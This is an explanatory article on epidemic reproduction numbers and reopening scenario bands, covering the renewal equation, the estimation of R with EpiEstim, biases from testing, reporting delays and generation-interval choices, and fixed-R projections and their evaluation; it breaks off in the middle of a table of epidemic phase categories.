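# Scenario Bands for Epidemic Reopening: From Ranges of the Reproduction Number to Low, Medium and High Risk

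## What the reproduction number measures and what a scenario band is

A scenario band is a range of reproduction numbers grouped under one label, such as low, medium or high risk. The reproduction number is the average number of people whom one case infects. Public health advisers use these bands when a government is considering lifting restrictions. At that point infections are falling, probably in large part because of the restrictions, and ministers have to choose whether to reopen schools, shops, offices or everything at once. Any reopening would increase contact between people, but nobody knows in advance how much infection this would cause, and the first reliable evidence arrives weeks later. Advisers therefore work out what would happen at several values of the reproduction number and sort the values by how bad the result would be.

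Much of the world faced this choice at once in spring 2020. *What's the way out?* (Sheikh, Sheikh and colleagues, 2020) reported that over 4.5 billion people were under some form of lockdown and listed the costs, including families falling into poverty and disrupted care for other illnesses. Ending the restrictions outright looked worse. Di Domenico, Pullano and colleagues (2020) fitted a transmission model to hospital admissions in the region around Paris in *Impact of lockdown on COVID-19 epidemic in Île-de-France*. According to the summary of their results in *Optimal strategies for COVID-19 prevention from global evidence*, lifting the lockdown with nothing in its place would have brought a second wave that largely overwhelmed the health system. The gradual plans they thought feasible relied on extensive testing and isolation, and kept schools closed and older people isolated.

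### The basic quantities

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. France's was about 3.2 in early 2020, so ten early cases led to about 32 more. R0 depends on how often and how closely people meet, as well as on the virus. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) give a range of 2.0 to 6.5 for early COVID-19 estimates in different countries in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R*.

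The effective reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each case infects, given the immunity, behaviour and rules at the time. Epidemiologists write Rt when the date matters. *Impact of Lockdown on the Epidemic Dynamics of COVID-19 in France* estimates that R was 0.47 under the first French lockdown, so ten cases led to about five new ones.

The susceptible fraction is the share of the population that the virus can still infect. The same French model estimated that 3.7% of the population had been infected by 10 May 2020, just before the country began to reopen. That leaves a susceptible fraction of about 96%, or somewhat less because the estimate omits people who had recovered before April.

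In the simplest models these quantities fit together in one line:

R = R0 × c × s

Here s is the susceptible fraction and c is the amount of infectious contact compared with normal life. With the French numbers, 0.47 = 3.2 × c × 0.96, so c is about 0.15. The lockdown and voluntary changes in behaviour had removed about 85% of infectious contact, while immunity had contributed very little. If c went back to 1, R would rise to about 3.1. The Royal Society's *Reproduction number (R) and growth rate (r) of the COVID-19 epidemic* (2020) contains the same warning for the United Kingdom that August: if people went back to mixing as before, each case would probably infect two or three others, and the epidemic would double every three to five days.

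The generation interval is the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. CDC's *Rt*, a page of the US public health agency's modelling handbook, gives the example of someone who catches the virus on Monday and infects a colleague on Friday, an interval of four days. The interval matters because R does not measure how quickly infections follow one another. HIV has an R0 of around 2 in some populations and influenza one of around 1.3, yet influenza spreads far faster. As the Royal Society explains, one influenza infection leads to the next within days, while HIV takes months or years.

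The growth rate, r, is the proportional change in new infections per day: 1,000 infections yesterday and 1,040 today make a growth rate of about 4% a day. Dividing 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) by r gives the doubling time, in this case 17 days. UK cases in March 2020, before the lockdown, doubled roughly every 3.5 days, which makes r about 0.2 per day. A rough rule connects r to R through the average generation interval T:

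r ≈ (R − 1) / T

With R at 1.2 and a generation interval of five days, r comes out at 0.04, the 4% a day of the example.

Analysts can compute the growth rate r directly from daily counts, whereas R also requires an assumption about the generation interval. Partly for this reason, Pellis, Birrell and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time*, prefer r for judging how fast an epidemic is moving. R is useful because it measures how much transmission would have to change for growth to stop or start. At an R of 1.25, preventing one infection in five stops growth. At an R of 0.8, infectious contact can rise by a quarter before growth begins. A government deciding what to reopen wants to know this margin, and analysts can't calculate it from r without the generation interval.

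### Why 1 is the dividing line

Suppose 10,000 people are infectious and R is 0.8. They infect 8,000 others, who infect 6,400, who infect 5,120. If R is 2, each round of infection is twice the size of the last. After n rounds, the starting number has been multiplied by R to the power n, so new infections shrink towards zero if R is below 1, hold steady if it is exactly 1, and grow if it is above 1.

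The same threshold applies when growth is measured per day. In the standard textbook model, each infected person infects others at a rate b per day and recovers at a rate g per day. The growth rate is b − g, and the reproduction number, R, is b / g, so the growth rate is positive exactly when R is above 1. No other property of the disease affects this threshold, which explains why politicians could use it in every country. The calculation assumes that R stays constant, but a large enough epidemic lowers R by leaving fewer people susceptible.

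### What R leaves out

Suppose two regions both have an R of 1.2 and a generation interval of five days, but one has 10 new infections a day and the other has 1,000. In both, new infections rise by a fifth every five days and roughly triple in a month, so the first region goes from 10 a day to 30 and the second from 1,000 to nearly 3,000. If we assume that one infection in 50 leads to a hospital stay, new infections at the end of the month will lead to about one admission every other day in the first region and 60 a day in the second. At a constant R, the first region would take about four months to reach the second's starting level.

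R is the same in both regions because it measures the trend in infections, not their level. A government that looked only at R would treat the regions alike, although one has months to react and the other may have days. In routine monitoring in April 2026, ACCIDDA's *CDC Epidemic Trends and Rt snapshots for AZ, CO, NM, and UT* (2026) listed COVID-19 as likely growing in Colorado, even though the share of emergency visits with a COVID-19 diagnosis there was very low. New infections can also be numerous when R is low. If 10,000 people are infectious, an R of 0.5 still means 5,000 new infections in the next round.

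The number of infections also affects how reliable the R estimate is. With 10 infections a day, one outbreak in a food factory can push the regional figure above 1. The UK government's *Government publishes changes to growth rates and R value* warned that at low incidence the estimates were not robust enough to inform policy. R is also an average, so it can hide wide variation in how many people each patient infects. The Correspondent illustrated this in 2020 with Singapore's first SARS patient, who infected at least 24 people in 2003. If 35 other patients had infected nobody, R across the 36 would have been two thirds, well below 1 despite a serious outbreak.

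Decisions sometimes depended on R alone. In early June 2020 one model estimated R for North West England at 1.01, with a 51% probability that the true value was above 1. Greater Manchester kept its schools closed because of that figure, although national policy was to reopen them. Pellis and colleagues, some of whom worked on the model, think this decision relied on a single, highly uncertain number and should also have taken into account the prevalence of infection and hospital occupancy. That seems right, because an estimate that leaves it so uncertain whether infections are rising or falling is a weak reason either to open schools or to keep them closed.

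The same value of R can also have different causes. In the formula above, halving infectious contact and halving the susceptible fraction have the same effect on R, but only the reduction in contact disappears when restrictions end. Pellis and colleagues give an example with an R0 of 4 and restrictions that would hold the reproduction number at 2 if nobody were immune. Once half the population is immune, R falls to 1 and the epidemic seems to be under control, but lifting the restrictions would bring R back to 2. Reopening fully without renewed growth would require 75% of the population to be immune. Distinguishing the effect of restrictions from that of immunity requires data beyond the observed R, such as antibody surveys and records of people's contacts.

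### Forecasts, scenarios and fixed-R projections

A forecast describes what the forecaster expects to happen, usually with probabilities, for example that hospitals will probably admit between 40 and 70 patients a day in mid-June. A scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held, for example how many patients hospitals would admit if shops reopened on 1 June and infectious contact rose by 20%. The scenario's writer does not claim that shops will reopen. Runge, Shea and colleagues call forecasts unconditional predictions and scenario projections conditional ones in *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections*.

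A fixed-R projection is a scenario that assumes R stays constant. If R is held at its latest estimate, the projection describes the status quo. *Forecasts, scenarios, projections*, a note published by the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the national health institute, says such a projection can also serve as a forecast over a very short period, because R has little time to change. But it says that Italy's 30-day projections of hospital beds, which held R constant, should not be read as forecasts.

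Reopening required scenarios because the government had not yet decided its policy. To forecast June infections in April, a modeller would have had to predict what the government would do in May, while the government was asking for help with that decision. In *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski compares this to a card player deciding whether to stay in a hand. Telling the player that they are about to fold doesn't help them decide, because they need to know the odds. A player who folds because the odds are bad also doesn't complain afterwards that the predicted loss never happened.

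In April 2020, modellers in Italy estimated hospital admissions and deaths under several degrees of reopening. The government kept schools closed, let most work resume between 4 and 18 May, and kept its limits on social gatherings. According to Fondazione Bruno Kessler, the scenario with those assumptions matched the summer epidemic very closely. More permissive scenarios had projected a much greater burden on hospitals. Italy didn't follow those scenarios, so the absence of that burden is not evidence for or against the model. The favourable assessment comes from institutes whose own researchers did the modelling, and one summer is a small sample.

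Scenarios usually come without probabilities, so a minister cannot tell from them which is most likely. Runge and colleagues describe how to turn a set of scenarios into a forecast, but the set must cover the full uncertainty about the influential factors, and someone must assign each scenario a probability. For decisions, they favour a design that pairs each option open to the government with different assumptions about what it cannot control. For reopening, that might mean computing R for "shops only" and for "shops and schools", each under a small and a large rise in infectious contact. If opening only shops keeps R below 1 under both rises, the government can decide without knowing which one will occur.

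### From scenarios to bands

A set of scenarios soon becomes too large to discuss in a cabinet meeting, so advisers can group the scenarios into bands. For illustration, they might call scenarios with R below 0.9 low risk, those from 0.9 to 1.1 medium and those above 1.1 high. A band may also include a condition on the number of infections, which deals with the problem of the two regions.

The practice spread in spring 2020, when governments began to quote R in public. The Correspondent reported at the time that Angela Merkel in Germany, Jacinda Ardern in New Zealand and Mark Rutte in the Netherlands all tied their policies to keeping R below 1. The UK published official estimates from May 2020 until December 2022. In the United States, the CDC still sorts places into categories by the probability that R is above 1, as described on its page *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)*. These categories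 describe only the present trend and don't show how a change of policy would affect it.

Analysts first estimate the last observed R, which in the UK described transmission two to three weeks earlier, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *The R value and growth rate* (2022). They project infections with R held at that value, then raise R by an assumed factor, called the contact multiplier, for each reopening step and project again. Next they compare the projections with hospital capacity and set the boundaries between low, medium and high risk. The government decides which measures go with each band. Some weeks later, the analysts check the scenario closest to what the government actually did against the infections that followed.

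## Estimating the last observed reproduction number

The projections for a reopening start from the latest value of R, which analysts have to infer. If records showed who infected whom, they could count the people infected on a given day and divide by the number of people who infected them, as CDC explains. Records almost never show this. Analysts do have daily counts of cases or hospital visits, and studies of households and traced contacts tell them roughly how long people take to pass the virus on. The renewal equation combines the two:

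I(t) = R(t) × [w1 × I(t−1) + w2 × I(t−2) + w3 × I(t−3) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t. The weight w1 is the share of a person's onward infections that happen one day after they were infected, w2 is the share after two days, and so on. The weights add up to 1 and describe how the generation interval varies. The bracket is the number of people infected recently, weighted by how infectious they are today, so dividing today's infections by the bracket gives R.

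### An estimate by hand

Suppose the weights for days one to five are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean interval is then 2.9 days, the value that CDC's *Behind the Model* gives for COVID-19 in 2026. Infections have been falling for some days:

| Day | New infections | Weighted past infections | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | | |
| 2 | 190 | | |
| 3 | 180 | | |
| 4 | 170 | | |
| 5 | 160 | | |
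| 6 | 150 | 179 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 170 | 169 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 120 | 162 | 0.74 |

For day 6, the bracket is 0.1 × 160 + 0.3 × 170 + 0.3 × 180 + 0.2 × 190 + 0.1 × 200 = 179, so R is 150 / 179 ≈ 0.84.

This R is the number of people each case would infect if conditions stayed as they were on that day. Cori, Ferguson and colleagues (2013), in *A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics*, compare it to life expectancy, which statisticians calculate from this year's death rates even though those rates will change during people's lives. Another version of R counts how many others the people infected on a given day eventually infect. It needs data from later days, so it is better suited to studying the past than to deciding what to do next week.

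In *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020) tested three estimators on a simulated epidemic. They set R0 at 2.0, cut it to 0.8 to imitate restrictions and then raised it to 1.15 to imitate a partial reopening. The method of Cori and colleagues followed even the abrupt changes when given the correct generation interval and every infection on the day it happened. Gostic and colleagues recommend this method for near real-time estimates but warn that real data will always give worse results than this test.

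### The sliding window

In the table, R rises from 0.84 to 1.01 and drops to 0.74 within three days. Transmission probably didn't change that much. More likely, the counts moved by chance, or a laboratory reported some results a day late. Cori and colleagues therefore assume that R is constant over a window of several days. In effect, they add up the infections in the window and divide by the sum of the brackets. For days 6 to 8, that is 440 / 510, or 0.86. They then move the window forward a day and repeat the calculation. Their software, EpiEstim, does this in the statistical language R, and they also published a spreadsheet version.

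EpiEstim also calculates a credible interval, whose width depends on the number of cases in the window. With 440 infections, the 95% interval around 0.86 runs from about 0.78 to 0.95. If every count in the table were a tenth as large, the estimate would still be about 0.86, but the interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 1.1, and the analyst could not tell whether infections were growing or declining.

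A longer window includes more cases and gives a steadier, more precise estimate, but it is slower to show a change. Cori and colleagues tried four window lengths on the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore. The one-day estimates varied too much to show a clear trend. Four-week windows gave smooth curves, but the estimated R fell below 1 later. They chose one week as a good compromise for these data, though it did not remove every artefact. Their highest weekly estimate, 2.4, coincided with a suspicious spike in cases on 1 October, which they think may have arisen because people surveyed after the epidemic misremembered dates.

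### The data source and missed infections

No data source captures every infection. If testing finds one infection in five, the analyst counts 30 new infections on day 6 of the example instead of 150, and the bracket shrinks from 179 to 35.8. The ratio of the two is still 0.84, because the missing share cancels out. An early version of the Cori method could therefore handle polio, in which only about one infection in 200 causes symptoms. However, Gostic and colleagues point out that the standard methods treat the data as complete, so their credible intervals leave out the uncertainty from missed infections.

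The share of infections that testing finds cancels out of the estimate only while it stays constant. If testing improves on day 6 and finds 24% of infections instead of 20%, the analyst counts 36 cases against an unchanged bracket of 35.8, and the estimate of R is 1.01. If testing gets worse and finds only 16%, the estimate is 0.67. In both cases the true value is 0.84. The error fades once the new share applies to the past infections in the bracket as well as to those in the window.

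Reported cases are the most prone to this problem. *Estimating the time-varying reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2* (Abbott, Hellewell and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine updated daily. Its estimate of R would rise if a country began finding more of its infections and fall if the country ran short of testing supplies. Reopening can itself change the share of infections that are found. If schools open with regular tests for pupils, the tests find infections that would previously have gone unnoticed, and R looks too high for a while. Counting only people with symptoms, as Italy did for its regional bands, removes much of this effect, as long as they keep getting tested at the same rate.

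The CDC estimates R from emergency department visits because it considers the share of infections that lead to these visits one of the most stable available. A more severe variant would still raise the estimate temporarily, since more infected people would need care, and a milder one would lower it. Hospital admissions and deaths depend less on testing but more on who is infected. If infections shift from older to younger people, admissions fall faster than infections and the estimate of R is too low. Deaths also lag by two to three weeks, according to Gostic and colleagues.

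Analysts overestimate R if they count imported infections as local. If 15 of the 150 people infected on day 6 caught the virus abroad, local transmission accounts for 135 infections and R is 0.75. The error could matter when a reopening plan includes the borders, because travel raises the count before analysts can learn much from it about local spread.

### The generation interval

The estimate of R will be too far from 1 if analysts assume too long a generation interval, and too close to 1 if they assume too short an interval. The rough rule from earlier, rearranged as R ≈ 1 + rT, shows by how much. If infections are falling by 4% a day, it gives an R of 0.88 for a mean interval of three days, 0.80 for five days and 0.60 for ten days.

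Restrictions are usually lifted when infections are falling. Assuming too long an interval then makes the estimate of R too low, so reopening looks safer than it is. Infectious contact can rise by 14% before growth begins if R is 0.88, but by 67% if R is 0.60. When infections are growing, the same mistake makes the estimate too high. The error is small when R is near 1, so the choice of interval rarely changes whether infections appear to be growing, but it can greatly change how much room there appears to be for reopening.

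Published values of the mean interval for COVID-19 differ widely. *Monitoring the reproductive number of COVID-19 in France* fixed it at seven days for estimates from May 2020 to August 2022. The CDC's value of 2.9 days comes from a study of Omicron, which became dominant in the winter of 2021–22. Some of this gap reflects a real change in the virus, and the Netherlands revised its interval when Omicron arrived. Keeping seven days through the Omicron months probably exaggerated how far R was from 1.

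Analysts rarely know when people were infected, so they often replace the generation interval with the serial interval, the time between the start of symptoms in one person and in the person they infect. The two intervals have the same mean but usually differ in spread, which also affects R. EpiEstim lets analysts enter a range of intervals. This widens the credible interval around R, but as Gostic and colleagues note, it does not correct the central estimate if the range is centred on the wrong value.

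### Delays and reports still to come

Someone who tests positive today may have caught the virus a week ago. If an analyst treats the report date as the infection date, the estimated curve of R will lag the true curve by about the average delay between infection and report. The estimate for today will therefore be too low when R is rising after a reopening, and too high when R is falling after a lockdown begins.

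The simplest correction moves the whole curve back by the average delay. This works reasonably well if the delay is short and similar for everyone. The delay from infection to death is long and varies between people, so shifting deaths back doesn't recover the true timing of infections. The estimated change in R will also be dated too late if the assumed average delay is too short, and too early if it is too long, in which case the change could appear to precede the policy that caused it.

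Another correction subtracts from each case's report date a delay drawn at random from the range of plausible delays. Abbott and colleagues used this in June 2020. It blurs the data, although it seems more realistic than a fixed shift. If 1,000 people all caught the virus on the same day, their test results would come in over a couple of weeks because some would fall ill or get tested later than others. Subtracting random delays would spread the estimated infection dates out even further instead of bringing them back to one day. Gostic and colleagues, among them Abbott, concluded that this flattens real peaks and can hide or delay a change in R. They prefer methods that reverse the spreading, or that find which possible infection curves would have produced the observed reports.

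Uncorrected estimates of R for the most recent days are too low because some case reports have yet to arrive. For example, if health authorities have so far received reports of only 120 of the 150 cases for day 6, the estimate of R is 0.67 instead of 0.84.

The remedy is a nowcast, an estimate of how many cases the final count will show. If authorities usually have 80% of cases by this stage, the analyst divides 120 by 0.8 and recovers 150. The correction depends on reporting speed staying the same. If the analyst assumes that only 70% have arrived, the nowcast is too high at 171, and R rises to 0.96. If reporting is slower than usual, the nowcast is too low. Abbott and colleagues left out the last three days because they didn't trust their correction for them. Germany's public health agency, the Robert Koch Institute, published a nowcast-based R throughout the pandemic, and in autumn 2020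 commentators noticed that the institute often revised recent values upwards.

### Window length and dating

A window that covers days before and after a reopening mixes two values of R. If R jumps from 0.8 to 1.2 when shops open, the estimate first rises above 1 on the fourth day with a seven-day window and on the eighth with a 14-day window, even with perfect and immediate data. Until then the estimate is too low, and after new restrictions it is too high for the same length of time.

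EpiEstim dates each estimate to the last day of its window, although the estimate describes the whole window. Gostic and colleagues recommend dating it to the middle. With a seven-day window, the latest estimate is then dated three days before the end of the data. Analysts have no estimate for those last three days, but they are less likely to mistake earlier transmission for current transmission.

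Abbott and colleagues tried windows from one to seven days and, at each date, kept the one that best predicted the next day's count. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, from a research group at ETH Zurich, used a three-day window but also calculated a second version in which R could change only on the dates of public health measures. The second version avoids blending the periods before and after a measure, but it can miss changes in people's behaviour that come before the rules change.

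Long estimation windows remain common where data are sparse. For the 2025–26 influenza season, *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* spread weekly counts evenly over the days, smoothed them over 14 days and ran EpiEstim with a 14-day window. This is reasonable for studying a season, but too slow for judging a reopening step after two weeks. Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, added to EpiEstim a more careful way of reconstructing daily counts from weekly ones.

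### When methods disagree

Each of these choices is defensible within some range, so competent teams can publish different values for the same place and date. *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?* (Brockhaus, Wolffram et al., 2023) compared eight sets of estimates for Germany. The teams assumed mean generation intervals from 3.6 to 10.3 days, and they often disagreed on whether R was above 1. When Brockhaus and colleagues reproduced the estimates and standardized the choices one after another, data, intervals, delays and windows affected the results at least as much as the statistical method did.

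The published uncertainty intervals often gave little indication of this. Two teams had very narrow intervals, while two others had intervals so wide that they almost always included 1. A narrow interval may simply mean that a team left out some sources of error. ETH Zurich's intervals widened in January 2021 because the group began to account for more of the uncertainty, but its central estimates stayed the same.

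In Bavaria, the disagreement became part of the debate about restrictions. On 27 October 2020 the state's premier, Markus Söder, cited an R of 0.57, and opposition politicians demanded looser rules. The Robert Koch Institute's value for Bavaria that day was 0.9. Söder's figure came from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research, which assumed a mean generation interval of 10.3 days, while the Robert Koch Institute assumed four. By the rough rule, an R of 0.9 with a four-day interval means that infections are falling by 2.5% a day, and the same decline with a 10.3-day interval gives an R of about 0.74. The difference in intervals could explain about half of the gap, and other choices must account for the rest. Infectious contact could rise by 75% before R reached 1 if R was 0.57, but by only 11% if it was 0.9.

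Norway's report of 30 June 2021 gave estimates of R for Oslo from three methods, and they fell on both sides of 1. An adviser who saw only one estimate could have told the city that infections were growing or shrinking, depending on the method. Publishing all three is less convenient, but it shows decision-makers that the data don't settle the question.

### How old the last observed value is

The last observed R describes the most recent infections for which analysts have enough data, which may have occurred well before the latest rule change. According to the CDC's figures for COVID-19, symptoms begin an average of 4.2 days after infection, and an emergency visit follows an average of 4.2 days later. Visits up to 20 June therefore mainly reflect infections up to about 12 June, and an estimate with a seven-day window covers 6 to 12 June. If shops opened on 13 June, an estimate published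 on 21 June would include almost none of the effect.

A government could then plan the next step using an outdated R. Suppose the last observed R is 0.8, but opening shops has since raised R by 15% to 0.92. If opening schools adds another 15%, R will be 1.06. Advisers who apply the schools' increase to the old value will get 0.92 and expect infections to keep falling.

Scotland was in a similar position in January 2022, during the Omicron wave. The Scottish Government's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2022) used data up to 17 January to estimate that R was between 0.7 and 1.1 as of 4 January. Ministers lifted restrictions on 17 and 24 January, so the estimate predated both steps. It was also very uncertain. The published range combined several models whose own limits ran from 0.2 to 1.8, which is consistent with both a rapidly shrinking epidemic and one in which each generation of infections was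 nearly twice the size of the last.

Testing also changed on 6 January, when people with a positive rapid test stopped needing a laboratory test to confirm it. Laboratory-confirmed cases would therefore have dropped even if infections had not, and any model that used them without an adjustment would have put R too low. Holiday disruption made recent trends even harder to interpret. The Scottish report's contact survey provided more recent evidence, with average contacts in the week to 12 January 20% lower than two weeks earlier. Such a survey cannot replace an estimate of R, because it doesn't count infections, but it can show whether behaviour has changed since the last observed value.

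### Current practice

EpiEstim is still widely used, although newer methods build the delays into the model. The best known is EpiNow2, the successor to Abbott and colleagues' first version. It starts with unobserved infections, simulates the delays until they appear in the data, and estimates R and the infection curve together. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) describes this as more principled than using case reports in place of infections, which gives a lagged estimate of R, but also as slow and sensitive to analysts' initial assumptions. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) proposes ConvRt, which also models infections directly but fits a smooth curve instead of running EpiNow2's long simulations. On six synthetic datasets, where the true R was known, ConvRt matched or beat existing methods in accuracy and in how well its intervals reflected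 the uncertainty. On real COVID-19 and influenza data, it gave results similar to those of the leading methods in a fraction of the time. However, its developers ran these comparisons themselves, and its speed does not correct for unrecorded changes in testing.

The CDC used EpiNow2 from 2022 to 2026, then replaced it, mainly because it wanted estimates for areas smaller than states. By June 2026 it was using a generalized additive model, a form of regression that fits smooth curves. The model takes daily emergency visits for a disease and adjusts them for the day of the week, late reports and the number of visits with other causes. It then forecasts visits for the next two weeks, shifts the series back by the average delay from infection to visit, and applies the renewal equation. The CDC publishes the result as one of its trend categories, but withholds an estimate if the disease caused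 no visits on more than a fifth of days in the past eight weeks. In the 2024–25 season, the new model predicted visits one week ahead at least as well as EpiNow2.

Estimating R for today depends partly on a forecast of emergency department visits, because most people infected today who go to an emergency department will go next week. In a steady epidemic, using the forecast gives a more current estimate than waiting for the data. Just after a reopening, however, the forecast continues a trend from before the rules changed, so the estimate of R is likely to be too low.

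The model also uses data from nearby areas, giving more weight to those linked by many commuters. This makes the estimates more stable for areas with few visits and can help detect a wave as it spreads from a city to its surroundings. But if one small area reopened while its neighbours kept their restrictions, the model would probably pull its estimated R towards theirs until enough local visits had accumulated.

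## Projecting infections with the reproduction number held fixed

To project infections, analysts run the renewal equation forwards with R held fixed. They multiply the weighted sum of past infections by R to get tomorrow's infections, add the result to the series and repeat the step for the day after. In the earlier example of falling infections, the weighted sum for day 9 is 157, so an R of 0.86 gives 135 new infections. Repeating the step gives 126 for day 10 and 119 for day 11. After a while, the irregularities in the starting data fade, and infections grow or shrink by the same percentage every day.

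### From R to a growth rate

That percentage is the growth rate, r. Analysts can calculate it without the daily steps, but they have to assume how much the generation interval varies. If everyone infects others exactly T days after catching the virus, infections multiply by R every T days, and

r = ln(R) / T

The simplest compartment model, the textbook model from the first section, gives

r = (R − 1) / T

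which is the rough rule used so far. The two formulas can differ noticeably. With R at 1.5 and T at five days, infections double every 8.5 days by the formula with the logarithm and every 6.9 days by the rough rule.

Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, showed that such formulas differ only in the assumed distribution of generation intervals. During steady growth, the number of infections a days ago was today's number times e^(−ra). Putting this into the renewal equation and dividing by today's number leaves

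1 = R × [w1 × e^(−r) + w2 × e^(−2r) + w3 × e^(−3r) + …]

If all the weight falls on day T, the bracket equals e^(−rT), which gives the logarithm. If the weights decline exponentially from the moment of infection, with a mean of T, the bracket becomes 1 / (1 + rT), which gives the rough rule.

Variation in the interval speeds up growth. If half of all onward infections happen after three days and half after seven, the mean is still five, but with R at 1.5 infections double every 8.3 days instead of 8.5. This is because the early infections start new chains sooner, which outweighs the delay in the late ones. For a given R and T, a fixed interval therefore gives the slowest growth, or the fastest decline if R is below 1.

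Real intervals usually lie between the two assumptions. In the compartment model, people are most likely to infect someone right after catching the virus, but Gostic and colleagues point out that real intervals, including those of COVID-19, need not follow this pattern. Most analysts use a gamma distribution, which can peak some days after infection. For this distribution, *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* gives the formula r = b × (R^(1/a) − 1), where a sets the shape of the curve and a / b is the mean interval. Setting a to 1 gives the rough rule, and a very large a gives the logarithm. With a mean of five days and a standard deviation of 2.5 (a = 4, b = 0.8), infections double every 8.1 days when R is 1.5.

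Wallinga and Lipsitch tested the formulas on the 1918 influenza pandemic, which had a median initial growth rate of 0.20 per day across 45 American cities. A study of Japanese households gave a mean interval of 2.85 days. With these figures, the rough rule gives an R of 1.57 and the fixed-interval formula gives 1.77. Using all the intervals observed in the households, they obtained 1.73, which is much closer to the fixed-interval value because the intervals varied little. The two formulas can differ much more for a slow disease. Hepatitis C has a mean interval of about 20 years, and for an epidemic growing by 9.6% a year, the rough rule gives 2.9 and the fixed-interval formula gives 6.8.

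### A city of one million

Suppose a city of one million people has 100 new infections a day and a fixed generation interval of five days. Fifty-six days contain 11.2 generation intervals, so an analyst multiplies the 100 infections by R to the power 11.2. Ignoring any new immunity, the projections are:

| R | Growth per day | Day 14 | Day 28 | Day 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.1% | 74 | 55 | 31 |
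| 1.1 | 1.9% | 131 | 171 | 291 |
| 1.25 | 4.5% | 187 | 349 | 1,220 |
| 1.5 | 8.1% | 311 | 969 | 9,400 |

An R of 1.25 produces only about 40% more daily infections than an R of 1.1 after two weeks, but four times as many after eight weeks. The city could therefore be on the worse path for some time before the difference was clear in noisy daily counts.

The figure of 9,400 is too high, even if R starts at 1.5. By day 56 about 114,000 people, more than a tenth of the city, would have caught the virus, and their immunity would be slowing the spread. At an R of 1.25 the total is about 25,000, or 2.5% of the city, so ignoring immunity matters much less.

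Assuming a fixed interval has the opposite effect, making the table's projections somewhat too low. With the gamma distribution above, the projection for day 56 rises from 1,220 to about 1,310 at an R of 1.25, and from 9,400 to 11,900 at an R of 1.5. The rough rule would give 1,640 and 27,000. That rule is good enough for a quick estimate when R is near 1, but not for projecting fast growth over two months.

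Analysts should also project with the same generation interval that they used to estimate R. Suppose infections are growing by 4.5% a day. An analyst who assumes an interval of five days gets an R of 1.25, and one who assumes seven days gets 1.37. If each projects with their own interval, both arrive at 1,220 infections on day 56, because the assumption cancels out. A third analyst who puts the published 1.37 into a model with a five-day interval gets 3,300. The choice of interval also affects the projection once analysts raise R to represent a reopening.

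### How uncertainty about R grows

Suppose the estimate of R for the city is 1.1, with a 95% credible interval from 0.9 to 1.3, which is not unusually wide. The two ends of the interval give 86 and 144 infections a day after one week, 74 and 208 after two weeks, and 55 and 435 after four weeks. By day 56 the range runs from 31 to 1,890, so the upper end is about 60 times the lower. The same estimate of R is therefore compatible with an epidemic that is dying out and with one that is large and growing.

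An error in the starting number of infections does not grow in this way. If the city really has 120 infections a day instead of 100, every number in the projection is too low by the same proportion. An accurate count of current infections may matter more than an accurate R for a projection of a few days, but R matters far more over two months.

The range on day 56 is also lopsided. The central value of R gives 291 infections a day, which is 260 above the lower end but 1,600 below the upper. For this reason, analysts usually draw many values of R from its estimated distribution and project each one. If the values follow a bell curve around 1.1, the projections for day 56 average about 460 infections a day, so a hospital planner who used only the central R would underestimate the average by more than a third.

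Even this wide range assumes that R will not change. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) describes a model that makes the same assumption. It estimates how easily each age group becomes infected and keeps these values at their last estimates when forecasting, because future changes in the risk of infection cannot be estimated from past data. The forecast intervals account for chance and errors in the data but not for changes in transmission. A 95% interval of this kind therefore has a 95% chance of containing the outcome only if behaviour, rules and the virus stay the same.

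### How far ahead the assumption works

The most extensive test of the assumption comes from a group at Imperial College London and its partners, who began publishing weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in March 2020. *Retrospective evaluation of real-time estimates of global COVID-19 transmission trends* (Bhatia, Parag and colleagues, 2023) compares the forecasts with what happened in 81 countries over 39 weeks, from 8 March to 29 November 2020. The group forecast deaths instead of cases because testing differed so much between countries. Each forecast combined three simple models with equal weight.

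For the week ahead, the group used the latest estimate of R and assumed that transmission would stay constant. For forecasts of up to four weeks, they pooled the latest estimate with those of earlier weeks, going as far back as the 95% credible intervals overlapped with the latest one and giving older weeks less weight. Many weeks contributed to the estimate if transmission had been stable for months, but only the most recent did after a sudden change. For these longer forecasts, they also lowered R daily as projected infections reduced the number of susceptible people.

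The one-week forecasts missed the observed number of deaths by about 40% on average (a mean relative error of 0.4), which was roughly as large as the day-to-day variation in reported deaths. The 50% credible interval contained 58.7% of the observations and the 95% interval contained 89.4%, so the 50% interval was a little too wide and the 95% interval a little too narrow.

The four-week method did about as well in its first week but worse later:

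| Four-week method | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Forecasts with an error smaller than the observed deaths | 91.1% | 66.0% |
| Observations within the 50% interval | 56.3% | 45.6% |
| Agreement on the phase of the epidemic | 41.7% | 28.9% |

Some very large misses raised the average error to 2.6. Two thirds of the four-week forecasts were off by less than the observed number of deaths, but such a forecast could still be nearly double the observed number. Bhatia and colleagues found the errors beyond four weeks unacceptable, so they stopped at four weeks.

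The last row of the table concerns the direction of the epidemic. Bhatia and colleagues adapted a set of categories from Abbott and colleagues, based on the share of sampled R values on each side of 1:

| Phase | Condition |
|---|---|
| Definitely growing | Less than 5% of values below 1 |
| Likely growing | 5–25% of values below 1 |
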